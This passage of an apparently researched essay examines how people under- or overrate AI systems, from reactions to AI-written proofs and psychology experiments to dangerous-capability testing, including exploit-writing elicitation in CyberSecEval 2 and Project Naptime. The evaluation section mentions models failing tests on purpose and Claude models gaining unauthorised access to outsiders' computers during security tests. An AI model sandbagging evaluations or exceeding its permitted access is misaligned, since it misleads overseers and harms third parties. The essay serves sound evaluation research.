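More broadly, Marcus argues that this success won't carry over to fields such as medicine or business. He points out that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing. Doctors and managers have nothing like it. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else.

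Marcus says he raised this objection before the proof, predicting in 2024 that methods with checkable answers would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. But Häggström recalls that in September of that year Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus may have been right that AI would do best in mathematics and still have underrated how well it would do there.

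The comparison is weak in one respect, because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, does many other things, such as writing software and answering everyday questions. AI's mathematical ability also doesn't depend entirely on Lean. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written in ordinary mathematical prose and without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

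But mathematicians can usually agree on whether something is a mistake, so even this doesn't show how well AI would do in a field where experts disagree. Marcus's prediction about medicine and business needs evidence from those fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, partly agrees with Marcus about the scope of the methods. He expects them to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But he thinks that includes research on better AI, so the proof alarms him.

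### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives mathematicians ideas that they can grasp, share and use. In the past, nobody could produce a very complicated logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true, so a logical proof usually came with an intelligible one. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede therefore deny that AI has really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They compare its answer to "42", a computer's answer to life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

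They applied the same standard to the Riemann hypothesis as they had to Navier–Stokes two months earlier, and they cite the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 about the importance of understanding in proofs. They also accept that a Lean proof gives certainty, so their disagreement with people who say AI solved these problems is about what "solve" means, not whether the answers are correct.

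The objection applies more to some results than to others. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results from 20 November by how well people had understood them. One proof, about a simpler fluid model, was already readable. The new Navier–Stokes paper had a broadly clear strategy but needed proper rewriting. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean, and Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify it enormously.

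If they do, the Riemann proof may one day satisfy De Toffoli and Duede, but Claude's contribution will be the same as it was in November 2026. Their standard is therefore a better guide to what people have gained from a proof than to what an AI system can do. Someone who read only that AI hadn't really solved the problem could easily and wrongly conclude that it couldn't find the answer.

### Whether theorems were ever the point

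Bessis argues that proving theorems is often not the hard part of mathematics. He writes in the subtitle of his essay that AI "could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". He gives the example of a theorem of his own that took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to state. He later used one of those definitions to solve a classical problem. The solution permanently raised his status as a mathematician, but he values the definitions more.

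He published this in April, so he can't have adopted his view to explain away the results that followed. He also admits that his profession had long rewarded the opposite. By its unwritten rules, he says, definitions were worth nothing and the best jobs went to people who proved the hardest theorems. In *If math is more than proof* (September 2026), the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson reported a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs had always been a proxy for understanding, and proposed that universities give similar credit for good explanations.

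A department that hired people for their theorems until 2026 and then decided that theorems didn't matter would be changing its standard, perhaps for good reasons. Bessis's argument also doesn't show that AI can't come up with useful definitions. One test would be whether mathematicians start using definitions that AI systems propose.

### How mathematicians reacted

Mathematicians were already arguing about the effects of AI before the largest results. On 3 September Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. On 5 October, the day before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Jeremy Avigad wrote in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026) that the responses he had read on mathematicians' blogs were generally positive and encouraging.

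The website Proofs and Prompts then invited short responses and published them as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find that two solutions to very different problems used a trick from his own work, and called them deeply creative. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

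Henry Wilton thought it would take months to check and digest the papers in his area, and said that releasing so many at once would be a great way to destroy the mathematical community. He also complained that OpenAI hadn't said how it chose the problems or how often its model failed. These are serious objections to how the company behaved, and someone can make them without underrating the model.

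Xiaolei Wu, who found nearly all the major open problems of his field on OpenAI's list, noticed that some people were still claiming the problems AI had solved in their own fields weren't so important. "But I guess I had already passed that stage," he wrote. He didn't say how many people made this claim, or whether they had thought the problems important before AI solved them.

Others were openly impressed. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said a human would have won "an instant Fields Medal" for one of the October proofs (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). After the Riemann proof, Yates wrote in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour.

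OpenAI gave two proofs of its Poincaré result in December, one of which used methods that Kim Morrison had helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison was delighted, but pointed out that only the other proof had a Lean version and joked that the one using these methods might be nonsense. Morrison then started a Lean version of that proof and invited readers to set their AIs to work on the missing parts.

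## Why people discount what machines do

Bowman's readers blamed ordinary career incentives for much of the underclaiming he found, but those affect only people who write research papers. Psychologists have looked for causes that could affect anyone, such as a wish to feel special or a strong reaction to a machine's mistakes.

Most of their experiments measure how much people value a machine's work or how willing they are to use it, not how capable they think the machine is. For example, someone can refuse to read a computer's poems and still know how good they are.

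### Protecting what makes people special

When AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people often seemed defensive about the news and talked about what AI still couldn't do. Monin heard people call each new advance "just mimicry and pattern matching". He and Santoro wondered whether people were treating AI as a rival group and changing their idea of what makes someone human so they could keep feeling special. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they tested this.

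Santoro and Monin listed ten attributes that they thought people share with AI, including logic, language and recognising faces, and ten that they thought were distinctively human, including humour, morality and love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. In five studies with 5,111 participants in all, the researchers found that mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect.

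Santoro and Monin named their finding "the AI effect", but it isn't the effect McCorduck described. If their participants had been discounting whatever machines can do, those who read about AI should have rated logic and language as less essential to human nature. Santoro and Monin predicted this, but it didn't happen.

The participants were also rating people, not machines, and someone who decides that love matters more than she used to think hasn't necessarily underrated a machine. News about AI can evidently change what people value in themselves, which might give them a motive for dismissing what machines do, but the experiments don't show anyone dismissing it. Reading one article may also affect people less than decades of watching machines take over tasks.

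### One story, two labels

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested whether people judge the same writing differently when they think AI wrote it. They ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024, and published the results in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*. In the first experiment, each participant read one of six poems by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written the poem and others that a poet had, then asked them to rate its quality, creativity and how much they enjoyed it. According to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, the AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average across all the experiments.

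The researchers tried hard to get rid of this penalty.

| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| First or third person, verse or prose, human or alien characters | No consistent change in the penalty |
| Asking readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry | No significant change |
| Having readers first see an article on AI's impressive abilities | No significant change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | A larger penalty in one experiment, but not in later ones |
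| Saying that a person had used AI as a tool | Readers still gave lower ratings |
| Using award-winning stories by human writers | Readers still gave lower ratings |

An article praising AI's abilities did not reduce how much readers marked the writing down, which suggests that they were not doing so because they thought AI wrote badly. They also marked down a person who had used AI by nearly as much as AI alone, 0.390 points against 0.393 in the experiment with award-winning stories. The most consistent explanation was that readers found the writing less authentic. Similarly, a person may pay extra for a hand-knitted jumper without thinking that machines knit badly.

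Taste doesn't explain everything, because some readers also rated the same words lower for quality when they were attributed to AI, and coming from a computer doesn't make a poem's wording worse. These readers misjudged the poem, but their ratings don't show how well they think AI can write. Raj told Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the study "does not speak to the quality of AI-generated creative goods".

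Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, came closer to measuring beliefs about ability. In 11 experiments with 6,801 participants, they showed people jokes, stories, poems and pictures. Participants felt more confident in their own ability to do the same thing when they thought the work was by AI than when they thought it was by another person, whether the work was good or bad. Reich and Teeny conclude that people judge their own creative ability against AI as a low standard. The effect was weaker for tasks involving facts, where people tend to think AI is at least as good as they are.

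People therefore seem to hold a low opinion of machines only at some tasks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019). Their participants discounted an algorithm's advice mainly on tasks that seemed subjective or in need of human judgement, even though algorithms often did better than people at them. We can't tell from Reich and Teeny's experiments whether their participants were wrong, since a low opinion of AI's jokes might be accurate.

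### Reactions to a visible mistake

A different explanation is that people give up on a machine too quickly after seeing it go wrong. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with a bonus for accuracy. One task was to predict how well business students had done on their course. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some poor ones, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Unlike the readers of poems, participants who chose the worse forecaster were making a mistake by their own standards, because it reduced their chance of a bonus.

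In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, to favour advice from algorithms, which they called algorithm appreciation. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. They gave the same advice more weight when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from people. Experienced professionals who made forecasts at work relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

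The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants hadn't watched the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst's turned against the model after seeing how it performed. People may first expect a machine to be nearly perfect and then lower their opinion of it too far. But both sets of experiments used simple forecasts, and people may react differently to a chatbot that apologises and tries again.

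People can also be right to think less of a machine after it makes mistakes. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants in a low-accuracy condition were somewhat more likely than others to think the AI did worse than the average person. Those who thought so also tended to depart further from its scores, though the correlation was weak (0.29).

### Why easy mistakes seem so damning

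People may react most strongly to mistakes that no competent person would make. Suppose a good maths pupil gets 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 80% and 20%. The weak pupil is ten times as likely as the good one to get an easy problem wrong (20% against 2%), but only twice as likely to get a hard one wrong (80% against 40%). A teacher is therefore right to worry more about mistakes on easy problems.

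In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason in the same way about AI, where that reasoning may not hold. They call this human projection. In their formula, the difficulty a person expects a task to have for AI is λ times its difficulty for people plus (1 − λ) times its real difficulty for AI, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, the person judges the task's difficulty for AI correctly, and if λ is 1, they assume the task is as hard for AI as it is for people.

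Researchers used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults recruited online. It failed about 20% of the problems whether people found them easy or hard, so knowing how hard a problem was for people didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do and 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. For every ten-point increase in the percentage of people who got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They should have lowered it by almost nothing for ChatGPT, so their estimates must have been too low for the hard problems, too high for the easy ones, or both.

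Participants also drew the wrong conclusions from examples of ChatGPT's answers. They lowered their expectations more when they saw it fail an easy problem than a hard one, and raised them more when they saw it solve a hard problem than an easy one. This may help explain why AI systems' miscounting of the r's in "strawberry" became so famous.

In another experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI. After each choice, they learned whether the one they had picked succeeded. The success rates were as follows.

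| | Problems that people find easy | Problems that people find hard |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

The best policy is to give easy problems to people and hard ones to AI. On ten of each, this produces 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 from using AI for everything and 10.1 from using people for everything. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Because of projection, the participants who used it for everything overrated it on the easy problems after seeing it do well on the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux had chosen the success rates to encourage this mistake, so the result doesn't show that it is more common than the opposite mistake. Participants who never used the AI would have lost an average of 4.3 correct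 answers relative to the best policy, compared with 1.2 for those who always used it.

Dreyfuss and Raux found underuse outside the laboratory. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, explaining where to install one would be a reasonable mistake, and recommending a brand of baby food would be an unreasonable one. The answers they used were equally useless, but 49% of the people who saw reasonable mistakes later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Only about 15 people in the first group and six in the second went on to use the chatbot.

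These parents saw only Dewey's failures, so their low opinion of it was understandable. But they were wrong to treat the stranger failures as evidence of a worse chatbot. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful.

### Generalising from one answer

People also have to use the few questions they ask a model to guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such guesses about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate.

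For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change people's view of how it would do on the other. The researchers trained BERT to predict when people would change their view, first to find more informative pairs and then to study the pattern. BERT predicted that they would do so 46% of the time after a wrong answer but only 32% of the time after a right one. For instance, a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect their view of how the model would do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong one might.

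This may not be the habit Millière and Rathkopf complain about, of taking failures more seriously than successes, because someone who is 90% sure that a model will answer an easy question correctly learns much more from a wrong answer than from a right one. The figures also measure only how often people changed their estimates, not by how much.

When Vafa and colleagues compared these predicted beliefs with what eight real models could do, they found plenty of overconfidence. People who saw Llama-2 70B answer an economics question correctly became more confident that it could solve a short arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. To find out where such mistakes would matter most, the researchers scored each belief as *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *b* is the probability a person gives to the model answering correctly, *y* is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is how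 much it matters to doubt wrong answers. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

With α set to 1, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. With α set to 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if they were 99% sure of its answer, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can encourage false confidence. The models differed little at this setting, however, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored only 0.392. These scores are close to the average chance people gave of a model being wrong on questions it did get wrong, so people had apparently given both models about a 60% chance of being right on those questions.

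Other studies suggest that people expect AI to be good or bad at things in the way a person would be. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. They also tended to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's average prediction of what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf was closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's.

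### Knowing how the trick works

If Brooks is right that AI "stops being magical" once people figure it out, people should become less impressed as they learn more about it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found some support for this in seven studies. In one, 234 undergraduates answered 25 factual questions about AI, then rated how far they would use it for four writing assignments, on a five-point scale from not using it to handing in its work unchanged. For every ten more questions students answered correctly, their average rating was about half a point lower.

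In another study, of 1,000 adults, those who knew less about AI were more likely to see it as magical and feel awe. These feelings statistically accounted for their greater interest in using it. Appel told a journalist that "understanding that AI is just pattern-matching can strip away the emotional experience" (quoted in Tangermann, *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret*).

According to Tangermann's headline, people trust AI less as they learn more about it, but Tully and colleagues measured willingness to use AI rather than trust in it. In the same sample of 1,000 adults, people who knew more about AI were less excited about it but rated it as more capable. In another study of 1,006 people, those who knew more were more willing to use AI for tasks that didn't seem to need distinctively human qualities, such as a sense of humour.

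These results are correlations. The researchers didn't teach a random half of their participants how AI works to see whether their opinions changed, and we don't know whether the people who rated AI as more capable were more accurate. But the results count against the idea that people underrate AI because they understand it too well.

### Old versions and wrong ideas

Some people who rate AI poorly may have judged it correctly when they last tried it. A Pew Research Center survey in early 2025 found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Many of those who had used it hadn't tried its best models. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that until the release of GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and only 7% of its Plus subscribers had used a reasoning model on a given day. After the release, the figures rose to 7% and 24%.

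OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model almost a year earlier. For most of that year, a typical user who called ChatGPT bad at mathematics may have been right about the version they knew, but would have been wrong about the best version available. Researchers make the same mistake when they cite an old model as evidence about current AI. However, Altman's figures only measure what people used, so we can't tell from them what people believed.

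Many people also have the wrong idea of how chatbots work. In a 2025 poll by the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, 45% of respondents thought that ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Someone who believes either has little reason to expect ChatGPT to solve a problem that nobody has solved before. But someone who thinks it looks answers up in a database may also trust its facts too much, because databases don't usually make things up.

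### What makes people overrate AI

People readily see minds where there are none. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched a film of moving triangles and a circle, and described it as a story of pursuit, fear and escape. A chatbot's text can give a similar impression of a mind, which Freire and colleagues propose calling "linguistic pareidolia", after pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in clouds.

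In a 2024 study, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults whether ChatGPT could have subjective experience. About two thirds thought it might have at least some, and people who used it more often thought so more strongly. This doesn't show that they overrated its abilities.

METR's trial with software developers is better evidence, because METR measured both how AI affected their speed and how they thought it had. AI slowed the developers down, but they estimated afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They had used the tools themselves, so ignorance or hype can hardly explain their mistake. Perhaps working with AI felt easier and they mistook this for speed.

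METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, and the early results suggested a real speed-up. But many developers were by then unwilling to work without AI, so they stayed out of the study or withheld the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR therefore considered the results unreliable. If AI had begun to save developers time, the optimistic estimate that was badly wrong in early 2025 may since have become roughly right.

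People also overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks, according to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026). Almost none of the participants said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", but 54% did when they had the chance, and 21% used it to work out what day it will be in two days if today is Monday. People's stated willingness to use AI can therefore be a poor guide to whether they use it, which is a reason for caution about studies that ask only about willingness. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites a 2026 experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but left them twice as confident.

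### Who is likely to be wrong, and which way

People probably judge an AI system largely by what they have seen it do, and they don't seem to have a general tendency to underrate machines. Someone who knows a model mainly from screenshots of silly mistakes will tend to underrate it on hard problems. If they then watch it solve a hard problem, they will tend to overrate it on easy ones.

People are also more likely to underrate AI for poems and jokes than for facts and figures. Those who use AI at work may overestimate how much it helps them, at least if they resemble the developers METR studied.

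Expertise could lead people to rate AI lower or higher, depending on what they are expert in. The professionals in Logg's study relied too little on an algorithm in their own line of work, while the people in Tully and colleagues' study who knew most about AI rated it as more capable. An experienced doctor or lawyer who knows little about AI might therefore be especially likely to underrate it, but combining two studies of different people doesn't show this.

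The experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Vafa and colleagues are the most useful here, because they compared people's expectations with what real models could do. Neither found that people simply underrate AI. But both used tests with clear right answers and models from 2023 or earlier. If people's expectations have risen more slowly than AI's abilities since then, people will underrate AI more now, even if they reason about it the same way.

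The participants in nearly all these experiments were also members of the public, many of them recruited through websites that pay people to take part in research. Bowman, Millière and Rathkopf complain about researchers, who know far more about AI and have reputations to protect. Testing their complaint would require recruiting researchers and showing them test results from a system whose abilities had already been measured on other tasks. Half would be told that the results came from a machine and half that they came from a person, and all would predict the scores on those other tasks. The researchers would show deflationary bias if they expected less of the machine than of a person with identical results, and the measured scores showed that they were wrong to do so.

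## How misjudging ability distorts safety evaluations

Before releasing a powerful new model, AI companies usually test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. They use the results of these tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, to decide what safeguards the model needs and sometimes whether to release it. If testers underrate the model, people may go without protection they need, while overrating it may lead the company to pay for unnecessary precautions.

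Testers first have to decide how much ability would be dangerous. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a model that writes software to spread through a network and do damage, such as wiping a server, with the threshold set at a 10% success rate.

A model that passes a test without using a shortcut has the ability being tested, but one that fails may also have it and have been held back by an auxiliary factor such as too little computation. A score earned without shortcuts is therefore a lower bound on ability, and the model may be able to do much better. A model may also fail on purpose, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour can't set an upper limit on ability unless the model cooperates.

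Even when a model performs at its best, its ability can be hard to measure if the tests are too easy. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR couldn't set a limit from the tasks alone. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the trend from earlier models.

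### Bringing out a model's ability

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), testers eliciting a model's ability should look for the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach.

The cheapest method is to write a better prompt, which helped to raise GPT-3's accuracy so much in the Delphi case.

Testers can also give the model tools and a better harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three harnesses on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and acting, another had it write a plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points across harnesses when Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs were counted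 as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only six points.

Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, gained the most from elaborate harnesses on the harder tasks. The simplest harness also had different browsing tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace cites an earlier experiment by Pimpale and colleagues (2025) that found a similar gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

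Models also tend to score higher when they can use more computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI. The models could use ten to a thousand times as many tokens as testers normally allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the limit was five million tokens per attempt instead of the usual 64,000 or so. Scores kept rising beyond the usual limits on that test and on tests of hacking, mathematics and computer work, though much less on some other benchmarks. Newer models generally did better with the large budgets, so a test with a fixed limit may underrate each new model by more than the last.

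McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers to each problem. In one version of the experiment, the models learned after each submission whether it was right. This feedback is realistic for hacking, where an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but not for medical diagnosis, where a patient can't tell a chatbot which of its answers is correct. In the other version, the models got no such feedback, and repeated submissions still helped.

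A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can retry unnoticed. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The same model is much less useful to an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm.

Testers can train the model further on tasks like those in the test. This may remove a habit of refusing, which could otherwise look like a lack of ability. It may also teach the model something new, in which case a pass shows that the model can learn the task, not that it could already do it. That is still worth knowing if an attacker could do the same training.

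*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers having evaluators stop only after making more effort than any likely attacker would, but calls this probably too conservative. It leaves open how much effort is enough.

### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

The best-documented case of poor elicitation began in April 2024, when Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a collection of security tests for language models. Some tests gave a model the code of a flawed program and asked for an input that would exploit the flaw. With 1 as the score for full success, GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 on one group of these tests and 0.16 on a harder group. Meta's researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

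Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, challenged how Meta had run the tests. They liked much about the tests, including that success was unambiguous and that the programs were new, so models couldn't have memorised the answers. But a model had to reply with only the answer. It couldn't write out any reasoning or run the program, whereas a human expert would try something, look at the result and try again.

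Google's team had been building a system called Project Naptime, which let a model reason at length, look through the code, run small programs of its own and watch what the flawed program did. Naptime also checked automatically whether each answer worked. The table gives the scores on the first group of tests, all from Google's own runs.

| Model | Meta's method, one attempt | Meta's method, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
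|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Google reported an improvement of up to 20 times, from the 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00, but this compares a single attempt with the best of several. With 20 attempts for each method, GPT-4 Turbo scored five times as high under Google's method as under Meta's, and with one attempt each, about 35 times as high. By all of these comparisons, Meta's method badly underrated the model.

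The weaker models gained much less, as one would expect if they lacked the ability. But Glazunov and Brand noticed that neither Meta's prompt nor their own told the models to exploit a flaw. When they added a sentence telling the models to do this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Anyone who had relied on the table alone would have underrated Flash, even after the work on tools.

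Google's first results also overstated the models' ability on the harder group of tests, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 with 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then found that many of the programs had an accidental weakness that made them much easier to crash. After they removed it, the score fell to 0.55, compared with 0.32 for Meta's prompt on the same corrected tests. Better elicitation still helped, but less than it first appeared to.

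Meta's practical conclusion was more defensible than its scores. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. Every test program contained a flaw, whereas real researchers spend much of their time working out where to look. But people who relied on Meta's method could miss a breakthrough, because even a much better model would have had to answer without reasoning or tools.

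*From Naptime to Big Sleep* reports that by November 2024 a successor to Naptime had found a previously unreported flaw in SQLite, a real database program, in time for the developers to fix it before release. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.02 in 20 attempts with Meta's method.

AI systems have become far better at hacking. McFadyen and colleagues report that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of their institute's simulated network attacks. Some models have also broken into real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computers during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet.

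### How much a failed test should reassure

Suppose testers think a new model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability. Their test would pass 70% of models with the ability and 5% of models without it. Out of 1,000 such models, 500 would have the ability, and 150 of those would fail. Of the 500 without it, 475 would fail. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the ability is therefore 150 out of 625, or 24%.

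If better elicitation raised the pass rate of able models to 95%, only 25 of them would fail, alongside the same 475 models that lack the ability. A model that failed would then have a 5% chance of having the ability.

Whether that is low enough depends on the harm from each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, and suppose that leaving out necessary safeguards does nine times as much harm as adding unnecessary ones. The expected harm is then 9*p* without safeguards and 1 − *p* with them. These are equal when *p* is 10%, so the company should add safeguards after the first failed test, when *p* is 24%, but not after the second, when it is 5%. With these figures, a failed test justifies leaving out safeguards only if at least about 89% of models with the ability would pass.

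Deflationary bias can affect this calculation in two places. Testers who assume that language models only imitate might start by giving the model a 20% chance of having the ability instead of 50%. After the weaker test, they would put the chance at 7% and clear the model, which would be a mistake if 50% was the right starting figure. Testers might also start at 50% but assume that able models nearly always pass. They would then report a 5% chance when the correct figure was 24%.

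Running the weaker test twice may not solve the problem. Two independent failures would lower the chance to about 9%, just under the threshold. But if the model failed both times because it lacked the same tool, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

The opposite mistakes are just as easy to make. If helpers give so many hints that 30% of models without the ability pass, about 24% of passes will be false alarms, even if able models pass 95% of the time. And if a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for adding safeguards rises to 25%, so the company should not add them even after the weaker test. People who exaggerate the harm from a miss, or ignore the drawbacks of safeguards, will take too many precautions.

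### A biology trial with 153 novices

A model can also have an ability that is of little use to the people testers worry about. Language models have outscored experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners in a real laboratory.

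In one study, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone over eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that stood in for making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

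Four people in the AI group completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the group without AI (6.6%). Before seeing the results, experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. They overrated both the novices and the help AI would give them. One reason may be that the novices couldn't tell good advice from bad. The models often suggested the wrong materials for one task, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

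But the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though this could have been chance. Its members also tended to get further through the tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Citing the trial as proof that AI can't help with such work is the mistake Bowman complained about, especially now that the models tested are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

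Needless safeguards have drawbacks too. A filter strict enough to stop an attacker may also turn away students and medical researchers, and it takes staff and computing power to run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, listed the company's strong biological safeguards among its commercially costly decisions in a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He defended them by saying Anthropic had seen concerning results in trials of how much AI helps people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for weapons. He was defending his company's record, so he had a motive to stress the sacrifice. But if those results are sound, the safeguards aren't needless, regardless of what beginners could do with the models of mid-2025.

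### Both errors in one safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The people who write one can underrate the model's abilities while overrating the safeguards around it, and both mistakes make the system seem safer than it is.

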